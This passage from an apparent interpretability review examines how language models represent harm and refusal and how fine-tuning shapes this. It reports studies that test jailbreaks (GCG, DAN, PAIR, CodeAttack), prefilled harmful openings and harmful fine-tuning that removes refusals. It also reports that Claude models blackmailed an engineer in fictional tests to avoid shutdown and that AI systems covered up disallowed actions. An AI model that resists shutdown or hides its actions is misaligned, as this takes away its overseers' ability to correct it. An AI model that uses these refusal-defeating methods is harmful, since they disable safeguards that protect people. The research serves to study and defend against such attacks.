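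The GCG result is surprising because Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that, in the same model, how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction strongly predicts GCG's success. Both results can be right, since one head supplies only part of the refusal signal and a suffix could reduce what other heads contribute. The strengthened compliance head may also outweigh a refusal head that remains active. Neither group tested these explanations.

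Some jailbreak prompts produced answers that began with a refusal and then complied. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens, then faded, and the model began to help. Measuring the refusal signal only at the end of the prompt would miss this, because the signal is still present at that point and fades during the answer.

### Hidden harm or missing refusal

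There are two main accounts of how a successful jailbreak prompt works. In the first, the prompt makes the model represent the request as harmless, so nothing triggers a refusal. In the second, the model still represents the request as harmful, but this doesn't lead to refusal. The first kind of prompt exploits how a model represents harm, while the second exploits the link between that representation and refusal. The difference matters for related models because fine-tuning might change one without the other.

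Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery favour the first account, with reservations. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, but the size of the drop did not correspond to the success rate. In Qwen 14B, a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" lowered the signal relatively little and succeeded 96% of the time. Their measurement may also have included some refusal, which is strong near the end of the prompt. When they averaged over the whole instruction to reduce this problem, the drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

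Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal at separate positions, and their results favour the second account. Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but for some the harmfulness signal stayed high. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of successful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

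Separating harmfulness from refusal may also settle an older disagreement. Arditi and colleagues note that the large fall they measured under adversarial suffixes seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. But if Zou and colleagues were measuring harmfulness and Arditi and colleagues mostly refusal, the second account predicts both results.

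*HARC* compared three kinds of successful jailbreak prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results suggest that the right account depends on the attack. DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, as the second account predicts. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both signals, as the first account predicts.

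PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, fits neither account. It pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed active, and the model still complied. *JailbreakScope* likewise found a refusal head still at full strength, so this is probably not an artefact of one method. Rewording may make the request look milder, and the refusal signal, though present, may be too weak to decide the answer. MPT 7B is also an exception. Removing the harmfulness component from its jailbreak vectors hardly weakened them, with 7% of jailbreaks surviving instead of 5%, so what its jailbreaks share is mostly something other than that component.

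Harm that a jailbreak prompt hides at first becomes at least partly detectable in the model's activations once the model begins to answer. In *HARC*, activations for DAN and PAIR prompts then resembled those for ordinary harmful answers, but the harmfulness signal for CodeAttack recovered only partly. The first account therefore describes only how the model processes the prompt.

### The same heads in related models

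*JailbreakScope* also compares two models that different teams fine-tuned from Llama 2. Vicuna 1.5 had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama 2 Chat also had reinforcement learning. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, He and colleagues still found the most important refusal and compliance heads in the same places in both models. They infer that this kind of fine-tuning barely changes the core refusal circuit.

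The same jailbreaks affected that head differently in the two models. At 7 billion parameters, ReNeLLM reduced the refusal head's score to 0.38 in Llama 2 Chat and GPTFuzz reduced it to 0.28, but both left it at 1.00 in Vicuna. PAIR left the head at full strength in Llama 2 Chat but reduced it to 0.69 in Vicuna. The difference may be partly because the head is less selective in Vicuna, where it scores 0.43 even on harmless requests. Two models can therefore have their main refusal head in the same place without the same prompt suppressing it in both.

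## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna have their main refusal head in the same place, but the same jailbreak prompts affect that head differently in the two models. So fine-tuning must preserve some of what a model uses to refuse and change the rest. Researchers often call safety training "shallow", which can mean at least three different things: the training changes the weights very little, it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, or it reuses features the model already had. None of these implies the others. A small change to the weights could create a new feature, and a model could use old features to refuse at any point in its answer.

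### Small changes to the weights

By 2024, several groups had reported that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, investigated what such a small change does. To control every detail, they created an artificial language in which each input combines a task with text to perform it on. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as a request to design a bomb is harmful but a request to design a bicycle is not. They trained small transformers to perform the tasks, then to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, which represented a refusal.

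They then compared weight matrices in the last layers before and after this safety training. The difference, ΔW, is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where u and v are directions and σ is a number. When an activation a reaches the matrix, each term adds this to the output:

σ(v·a)u

Suppose σ = 2 and v = (0, 1). An activation of (1, 0) has no component along v, so the term adds nothing. An activation of (0.6, 0.8) has a component of 0.8, so the term adds 1.6u.

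In the trained models, the v directions lined up with the activations of unsafe inputs, and ΔW had almost no effect on safe ones. The u directions lay mostly outside the space of outputs the original matrix could produce. Safety training had therefore moved unsafe inputs into a separate region of activation space and left safe inputs roughly where they were. When the researchers added an enlarged ΔW to a model with weak safety training, the model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe inputs normally.

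ΔW had little effect on successful jailbreak inputs, so the model processed them much like safe inputs. This fits the account in which a jailbreak hides a request's harm from the model, although the evidence from real chat models is more mixed. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But they compared pretrained models with the finished chat models, so the difference includes what the models learned about following instructions as well as refusing.

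A small weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) is good evidence that a chat model keeps most of its base model's internal mechanisms. It is much weaker evidence that two chat models built on that base refuse in the same way, because refusal depends on what fine-tuning changed, and two small changes can point in unrelated directions.

### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models' outputs instead of their weights. They ran 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer, through the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At every token of the answer, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat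 model continued it much as the base model would.

They trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

A base model can already continue a refusal, because its training text contains many. On its own, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such an opening likely.

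When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and changed its predictions most for the first few tokens. In a separate experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on such examples produced a rate of 88.9%. Adding a strong penalty on changes to the predictions for the first five tokens, and a weak one for the rest, kept the rate to 4.6%.

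This concentration at the start of the answer fits with where researchers usually find the refusal direction, which is at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. The concentration isn't specific to safety, though. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version on 512 chat conversations, and the predictions also differed more than three times as much near the start of the answer as over the whole answer.

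Developers can train refusal to extend past the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on extra examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterward, attacks that supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful response succeeded only 4.5% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard preference optimization in three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. The gain extended past the opening, and between tokens 20 and 100 average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method.

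The model's internal representation of harmfulness also seems to last longer than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of an answer. Activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer the further the answer had gone. Activations at the answer's own last token separated them much less well. The information is present, but the model makes little use of it while answering normally, which resembles the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in prompts.

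How far into a response a model can still refuse depends largely on how its developer trains it. Two models built on the same base can differ widely in this, so a prompt that forces a compliant opening could succeed on one and fail on the other even if they share a refusal direction.

### Old features in a new role

Galichin and colleagues make the strongest case that chat models reuse their base model's features. They tested whether a dictionary of features learned from a base model still describes its chat version. They trained sparse autoencoders at three depths in each of six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, and the autoencoder could use only 100 of them for any one token.

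They then gave the same autoencoders activations from the chat models. The autoencoders rebuilt these activations fairly well, with a loss of 7% to 9% depending on the comparison. If fine-tuning had created many new directions, the autoencoders would have lacked them and rebuilt the activations badly.

Most of this loss has little to do with fine-tuning. The autoencoders were trained on web text, and switching to chat text while staying in the base model raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. The gap between the original autoencoders and ones trained on the chat models themselves was about 9%. This probably understates the difference slightly, because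 the chat autoencoders had only a quarter as much training data.

Good reconstruction might simply mean that fine-tuning had barely changed the activations. To rule this out, the researchers ran identical web text through both models and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, they computed two ratios. The explained ratio is

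ER = |x_chat − x̂_chat|² / |x_chat − x_base|²

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. Here x̂_chat is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The intersection ratio counts features:

IR = features active in both models / features active in either

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary captured much of what was different about the chat model. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67. The chat model often activated different features from the same dictionary, as feature drift predicts.

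Both ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Beating the base activation is fairly easy on tokens chosen because the base activation is far from the fine-tuned one, and a ratio of 0.5 still leaves an error half as large as the gap between the models. Some of that error could come from new features. The researchers also don't report the intersection ratio for tokens on which the two models agree. That comparison is needed because tiny differences in activation can change which features make the top 100, so some mismatch would appear even without drift.

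Their refusal experiment is more direct. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the chat model's refusal direction in the usual way, as a difference in means. They then ranked the features in the base model's dictionary by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and picked the top 64. They did this twice, once with feature activity from the chat model and once with activity from the base model. Only five features appeared on both lists.

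They used the features in each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, then tested each approximation on the chat model, which had a safety score of 1.0 before any intervention.

| Features picked by their activity in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safety score after removing the rebuilt direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
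| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |

The direction built from the chat model's feature list disabled refusal about as well as the true refusal direction did, while the one built from the base model's list mostly failed. All the features come from a dictionary trained only on the base model, so the chat model can evidently refuse using features that already existed in the base model. But those features weren't the ones that marked harmful requests in the base model.

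The removed direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction. By the 1 − c² formula, removing it should leave 74% of the signal, yet refusals almost disappeared. This is another sign that low cosines can understate how well an edit will work. The 64 features also fail to reproduce 74% of the refusal direction. That remainder may consist of many weaker old features, or partly of something new. The experiment shows that reused features are enough to switch refusal off, but it does not rule out other components of refusal.

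The base model had no chat template, so the researchers formatted its prompts differently and read its activations at a line break, which may explain some of the mismatch between the lists. Still, an overlap of five in 64 is very low, and the interventions show that the difference affects behavior.

The result is evidence both for and against the claim of inherited weakness. The chat model inherits the dictionary of features, but it learns to use them for refusal in post-training. Galichin and colleagues studied only one chat model per base, so they can't tell how often training by separate teams would lead to the same features being used.

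### Features that look new

Other researchers have found features that seem to exist only in the chat model. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes a single set of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses them to rebuild both models' activations. Each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model:

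base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If a feature's base direction has a length close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the base model, and researchers count it as chat-only.

Many such features are artefacts. Minder and colleagues showed that the original crosscoder's penalty, which is meant to limit the number of active features, can produce them in two ways. The penalty for each feature is the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, for example, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature.

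The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicate features. If both models represent a concept with a strength of 1 and directions of length 1, storing it as one shared feature adds a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Storing it as separate base-only and chat-only features adds 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. If a crosscoder learns the duplicates, a concept that the base model already represents will appear as a new feature of the chat model.

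Minder and colleagues therefore used a different rule, which limits how many features can be active at once, so that duplicates take up two places where a shared feature takes one. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, then tested whether each supposed chat-only feature also helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 found with the original rule did, while most of those found with the new rule did not.

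The remaining features included some for false statements by the user, for questions about the model's own experiences, and for several kinds of refusal. One refusal feature responded to requests for harmful instructions, while another responded to stereotypes about groups of people but not at all to a question about making a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens, where researchers also look for the refusal direction.

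These features affect what the model does. The researchers tested this by adding them to the base model's activations and letting the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Over the opening tokens of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the less specific half closed 6%. The full set of features closed only 78%, so the crosscoder misses part of what chat training changed.

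Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss some features that are exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders favor shared features, because a feature that serves both models reduces the error in both.

Even a feature that passes every check may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has become active in different situations. This is because the crosscoder uses the same feature strengths for both models. Suppose a base model has a feature for polite apologies in letters, and chat training makes it active on harmful requests as well. On those requests, only the chat model's activations contain the apology direction. The crosscoder can describe this best with a feature that has a chat direction and no base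 direction, so the old feature will look new.

Autoencoders trained on the difference between the two models' activations have the same problem. Galichin and colleagues report that Aranguri and colleagues (2025) used this method to isolate features responsible for refusal. But if a feature is active in the chat model and inactive in the base model, its direction remains in the difference whether or not the base model uses that direction elsewhere.

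Both sides studied Gemma 2 2B at neighboring layers, and both found features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model but not in the base model. They disagree about whether the base model already had the directions of these features for some other purpose. Comparing those directions with a dictionary trained on the base model would help settle this. On present evidence, directions reused from the base model are enough to control refusal, and entirely new refusal features remain possible but unproven.

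The dispute over whether safety training creates refusal features or selects existing ones matters less for inherited weakness than one might expect. Either way, two teams training the same base model may end up with different refusal features, so the base model does not determine how its chat versions refuse.

### Where safety training doesn't reach

Where the safety training of several descendants leaves the same gaps, they may all fall back on what the base model learned.

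Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for such gaps. Some of the company's models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools that the models could use in these tests. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover such situations, and that the models fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

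Several experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the effects of its training were partly tied to the name. In another experiment, the researchers changed the base model's predictions directly by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the later chat training was generic. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

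Training on the problem itself generalized less well. About 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised people facing their own dilemmas, did equally well on the test and better on a broader audit of the model's behavior. How well safety training generalizes therefore depends heavily on what the examples contain.

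AI systems also misbehave outside fictional tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey added that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

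These findings concern a model's own misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues inferred the return to pretraining from behavior, without tracing it to particular features. Their results don't show that jailbreak prompts cause the same return. But if prompts in rare languages or odd formats do cause it, models from several developers could all fall back on the same base model on those prompts, even if they refuse by different means elsewhere.

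A model's default behavior can also change before safety training begins. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before alignment fine-tuning, trained them on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to hold. Models that then received identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which documents were used. Two teams could therefore start from the same base, use the same safety data, and still get models that behave differently in situations the data doesn't cover.

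## Whether the base model already has a refusal direction

A base model might already have a refusal direction, not just the features that refusal later depends on. If pretraining produces this direction and safety training only strengthens it, separate teams that start from the same base model should end up with much the same direction.

Researchers disagree about whether a base model already has a refusal direction, partly because they use different tests, and a base model can pass one and fail another. Some check whether harmful requests push the base model's activations along the chat model's refusal direction. Others compute a direction in the base model and measure its cosine similarity with the chat model's. Still others add or remove a direction and count refusals.

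### An early check on activations

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through both versions and computed the cosine between each activation and the chat model's direction. In both versions, the cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction exists before safety training and that the model learns to use it for refusal during that training.

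The researchers did not add or remove the direction in the base models, which they assumed do not refuse. The check therefore shows that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests along this direction, but the direction might represent harm rather than refusal. That is more likely because of where they measured. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers ended each instruction with a line break, in both versions, and measured there. This left out the template's closing markers, where Zhao and colleagues located refusal.

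A base model can also pass the check even if its own direction is nearly perpendicular to the chat model's refusal direction. Suppose the base model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart, and the line between them has a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's direction. Along the chat model's direction, the two averages are still 10 × 0.155 = 1.55 units apart. If individual requests vary by about 0.5 units along that direction, the two groups hardly overlap, and the base model passes. This probably doesn't fully explain the four models' results, because their cosines were close to those of the chat models.

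### Base models that refuse

In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues showed that base models can refuse harmful requests. They formatted 100 harmful instructions as a user's requests to an assistant, gave them to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted the answers that began with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like a chat model's.

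The researchers then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a refusal direction in each base model and each chat model. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and also made them refuse harmless ones. The chat model's direction worked as well as the base model's own, though the answers were worded slightly differently. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction eliminated nearly all the base model's refusals.

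A direction from the chat model changes what the base model does, which is much better evidence of inheritance than cosine similarity. Kissane and colleagues concluded that in these two families, chat training mostly strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining already formed.

LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. It also refused about half the requests, but bluntly and briefly, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gives long moral explanations. Adding Vicuna's direction to LLaMA 1 still induced refusals, but adding LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or doesn't know how. Removing a direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own direction was removed, but not when LLaMA 1's was. The two models therefore seem to refuse by different means, although LLaMA 1 is also a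 weak model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, which could explain some of the inconsistent results.

How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt. When the text shows an assistant receiving a harmful request, a refusal is a plausible continuation. One reader of the results suggested that a base model would portray a "henchman" as much less scrupulous. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers and 100% when it also described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were incompetent.

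### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

LLaMA 1's developers collected its training data before ChatGPT came out. The other two models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came later, when the web already contained many copies of ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. A base model trained on such text has, in effect, had a little refusal training.

Some readers of the work by Kissane and colleagues doubted that Qwen and Gemma are base models in the usual sense. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, its pretraining data includes instruction-following examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text. Filtering alone could encourage refusals, because removing unsafe answers makes a refusal a more likely continuation of a harmful request.

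Kissane and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that they could not see exactly how the developers had pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. The details about Qwen also concern Qwen2, not the Qwen 1.5 model they tested. Their best reply is that LLaMA 1 and Pythia also refuse, although neither learned from ChatGPT. They suspect that base models pick up refusals from the many people online who say they don't know how to help, which would fit the incompetent refusals. The reader who had blamed filtering largely withdrew that explanation because of LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and chatbot text might explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

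The reply shows that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot text, but not that such a model refuses by the same means as its chat version. LLaMA 1 is the only model from before ChatGPT on which Kissane and colleagues tried adding and removing directions, and it is the one where the mechanisms didn't match. Results from one old, weak model can't prove that chatbot text causes the match in Qwen and Gemma, but that explanation remains possible.

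Developers can also put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that, before any supervised fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% on two base models whose pretraining included safety reflections. Whether a base model already refuses therefore depends partly on its developer's choices, and a finding about one base model may not hold for another.

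### Moving the base model's direction into the chat model

Kissane and colleagues got their strongest results by moving a chat model's refusal direction into its base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from base model to chat model, and compared refusal with truthfulness.

A truthfulness direction can be computed as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction was very similar in the base model and in Meta's Instruct release. Adding or subtracting it can flip a model's answer about a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88 when applied to that model on statements about cities, and the base model's scored 0.90. Across six topics, the two scores never differed by more than 0.04.

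Refusal gave a different picture. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine with the Instruct model's. Du and colleagues then tried both directions on three chat models, removing them to reduce refusals of 100 harmful requests and adding them to induce refusals of 100 harmless ones:

| Chat model | Harmful requests refused, no change | After removing its own direction | After removing the base model's | Harmless requests refused after adding its own | After adding the base model's |
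|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, post-training changes the refusal direction, and the base model's direction has little effect on the chat model, as Du and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same about Qwen, but removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction. The figures from both research groups therefore suggest that Qwen's base and chat models largely share a direction.

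The Llama result has a different weakness. Removing the direction computed in the base model only lowered that model's own refusals from 21% to 17%, although adding it made the model refuse 59% of harmless requests. With so few refusals to begin with, the method may have failed to find the right direction, and a direction whose removal has so little effect in the base model is a poor test of inheritance.

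Du and colleagues also tested a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they call an intermediate model. It comes from the Tülu 3 project and is not a stage in Meta's own training, so separate teams built it and Meta's Instruct model from the same base. Removing the Tülu model's refusal direction from the Instruct model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two models evidently share much of their refusal mechanism.

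The base model's refusal direction does not explain what the two siblings share, because removing it had almost no effect on either one. The shared part could come from the base model in some form that the difference in means missed, or from similar safety data. Oddly, removing the Tülu direction lowered refusals less in the Tülu model itself, from 99% to 79%, than in its sibling.

### Checkpoints of Olmo 3

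The most detailed evidence against inheritance comes from Olmo 3 7B, whose published checkpoints let researchers follow a direction through training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the base model and another in the chat model, in each case using layer 16 activations at the template token just before the model's answer. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

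To judge whether this is more than chance, he compared it with random directions. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.012. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes chance similarities larger, so he also drew random directions with the same pattern of variation. Of these, 95% had a cosine below 0.070. The base model therefore has something weakly related to the chat model's refusal direction. Noise doesn't explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical.

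The base model's direction also didn't move closer to the chat model's during the third and last stage of pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints from that stage, its cosine similarity with the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its cosine similarity with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1 as it stabilized. These checkpoints come after midtraining, when the model had already seen instructions and worked-out reasoning, so they can't show whether that data moved the direction earlier.

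Reblitz-Richardson measured how the model represents moral content, using a "moral subspace" built from three directions, each of which separates morally loaded text from neutral text in one dataset. After 1,000 training steps, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version, and later training left it there. On this evidence, a chat model inherits its representation of moral content from pretraining but gets most of its refusal direction afterwards.

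Some of the gap between 0.757 and 0.155 may come from where Reblitz-Richardson took his measurements. He measured the moral subspace by averaging over the words of ordinary text, which a base model handles well, but he measured the refusal direction at a template token that matters mainly to a chat model. He also did not report adding or removing the base model's direction in the chat model.

Two other studies suggest that post-training shapes the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B for safety in three ways: on example answers, on answers with written reasoning, and with a form of preference optimization. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced, even though the training data was largely the same. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry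 reflects refusal training*, found that training a much smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, on the first words of refusals changes its activations in ways that partly match the chat model's refusal direction.

### Why the results differ

The models' ages don't explain why the results differ. If chatbot text in pretraining were enough to produce a shared direction, Olmo 3 should have one, since it is newer than Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 and its developers deliberately gave it instruction data. The results for Gemma 2 9B are even harder to explain by age, because they support inheritance in one study and count against it in the other.

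For Gemma, the result depended on which model the direction came from. Removing the chat model's direction from the base model stopped its refusals, but removing the base model's direction from the chat model left it refusing 87% of harmful requests. The 1 − c² formula can't explain this by itself, because the cosine is the same both ways, but the strength of the refusal signal might explain it.

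A moderate similarity between the two directions could explain both results. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 1, and the directions have a cosine of 0.6. Removing one then leaves 64% of the signal along the other. A base model with a signal of 1.5 would drop to 0.96 and stop refusing, while a chat model with a signal of 10 would drop to 6.4 and still refuse. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the lower refusal rates of base models.

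When a direction is added to a model's activations, its length matters as well as its angle. Chat training may push the representations of harmful and harmless requests further apart, which would make the chat model's direction longer. Adding it to the base model would then change the activations more than adding the base model's direction to the chat model.

For refusal, Du and colleagues also used different prompt templates, with the official template for each chat model and their own for the base models. For truthfulness, they gave both models the same plain statements. The templates could therefore explain part of why the truthfulness direction was preserved while the refusal direction changed. Computing the chat model's refusal direction once with each template would show how much the template alone changes it.

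A refusal direction can vary with the choice of prompts even when the model stays the same. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from small random subsets of their prompts, its cosine with the original averaged 0.96. The average was 0.70 when they compared the original with a direction computed from an independent set of prompts. A cosine of 0.7 between a base model and its chat version could therefore come from the choice of prompts alone. A cosine of 0.155 is much harder to explain that way, particularly since Reblitz-Richardson used the same contrast for both models.

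The token position matters too. For Llama 3.1, the selection procedure chose the last token of the prompt in the Instruct model but the fourth from last in the base model. The base model's template ends with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so that position is probably at or near the end of the request, where a model is more likely to represent harm than refusal. Even fine-tuning an aligned release can change where researchers find the direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). But position can't explain everything, because Du and colleagues took both of Gemma's directions at layer 23 and the last token, and the base model's direction still had little effect on the chat model.

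An intervention can succeed even when the cosine is low. The Llama base model's direction had a very low cosine with the Tülu model's, yet adding it made the Tülu model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues call this abnormal and suggest that the Tülu model is unusually prone to refusing. We therefore can't predict from the cosine of 0.155 in Olmo 3 what adding the base model's direction to the chat model would do.

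### Inherited recognition, new decision

Many of these findings are compatible if chat models inherit the ability to recognise harm from the base model and learn during safety training to refuse when they recognise it. In the base models that Arditi and colleagues checked, harmful requests would then produce activations along the chat model's refusal direction, because that direction partly represents harmfulness. The base and chat models' full directions could still have a low cosine similarity, since the part that represents the decision to refuse would be new.

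This account can also accommodate the results of Kissane and colleagues. Adding the chat model's direction to a base model would make it represent the request as harmful, and it would then predict that an assistant refuses. Removing the direction would hide the harm, so the base model would no longer predict a refusal. The base model would need to represent harm and predict that assistants refuse harmful requests, but it would not need a refusal direction of its own.

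An experiment on the Olmo 3 chat model offers some direct support. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and replaced part of the model's activations for one request with the corresponding part for the other. Swapping only the component along a harmfulness direction changed the refusal signal about a third as much as swapping everything, and nearly as much as swapping the whole moral subspace. Refusal therefore draws on the model's recognition of harm, but little on its broader moral knowledge. Swapping only what lay outside the moral subspace had about three-quarters of the full effect, so refusal also depends heavily on something else. The two shares add up to slightly more than the whole, which is within the margin of error. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on moral content much more broadly.

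Nguyen and colleagues also argue that recognition of harm comes from pretraining, because activations at the first layer already affected refusal in nearly all their fine-tuned models. The evidence is indirect because it comes from models that had already had safety training. An effect at the first layer may also reflect little more than the words of the request.

Feature drift would also fit a low cosine similarity, because safety training could combine existing features into a direction that the base model never used. A base model might also have several ways of declining, such as pleading ignorance or objecting on principle, and safety training might strengthen only one of them. That would fit LLaMA 1, whose own direction led to pleas of ignorance, while Vicuna's refusals moralise.

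The simplest account, that safety training only strengthens a direction the base model already uses, can't be true of every model. It fits Qwen 1.5 0.5B well, because a direction taken from either the base model or the safety-trained model works in both. It fits Gemma 2 9B less well and does not fit Olmo 3.

Chat models may inherit the ability to recognise harmful requests from their base model but learn to refuse them through each team's separate training. If so, jailbreak prompts that disguise a request's harm should transfer between chat models built on the same base better than prompts that leave the harm recognisable but suppress the refusal.

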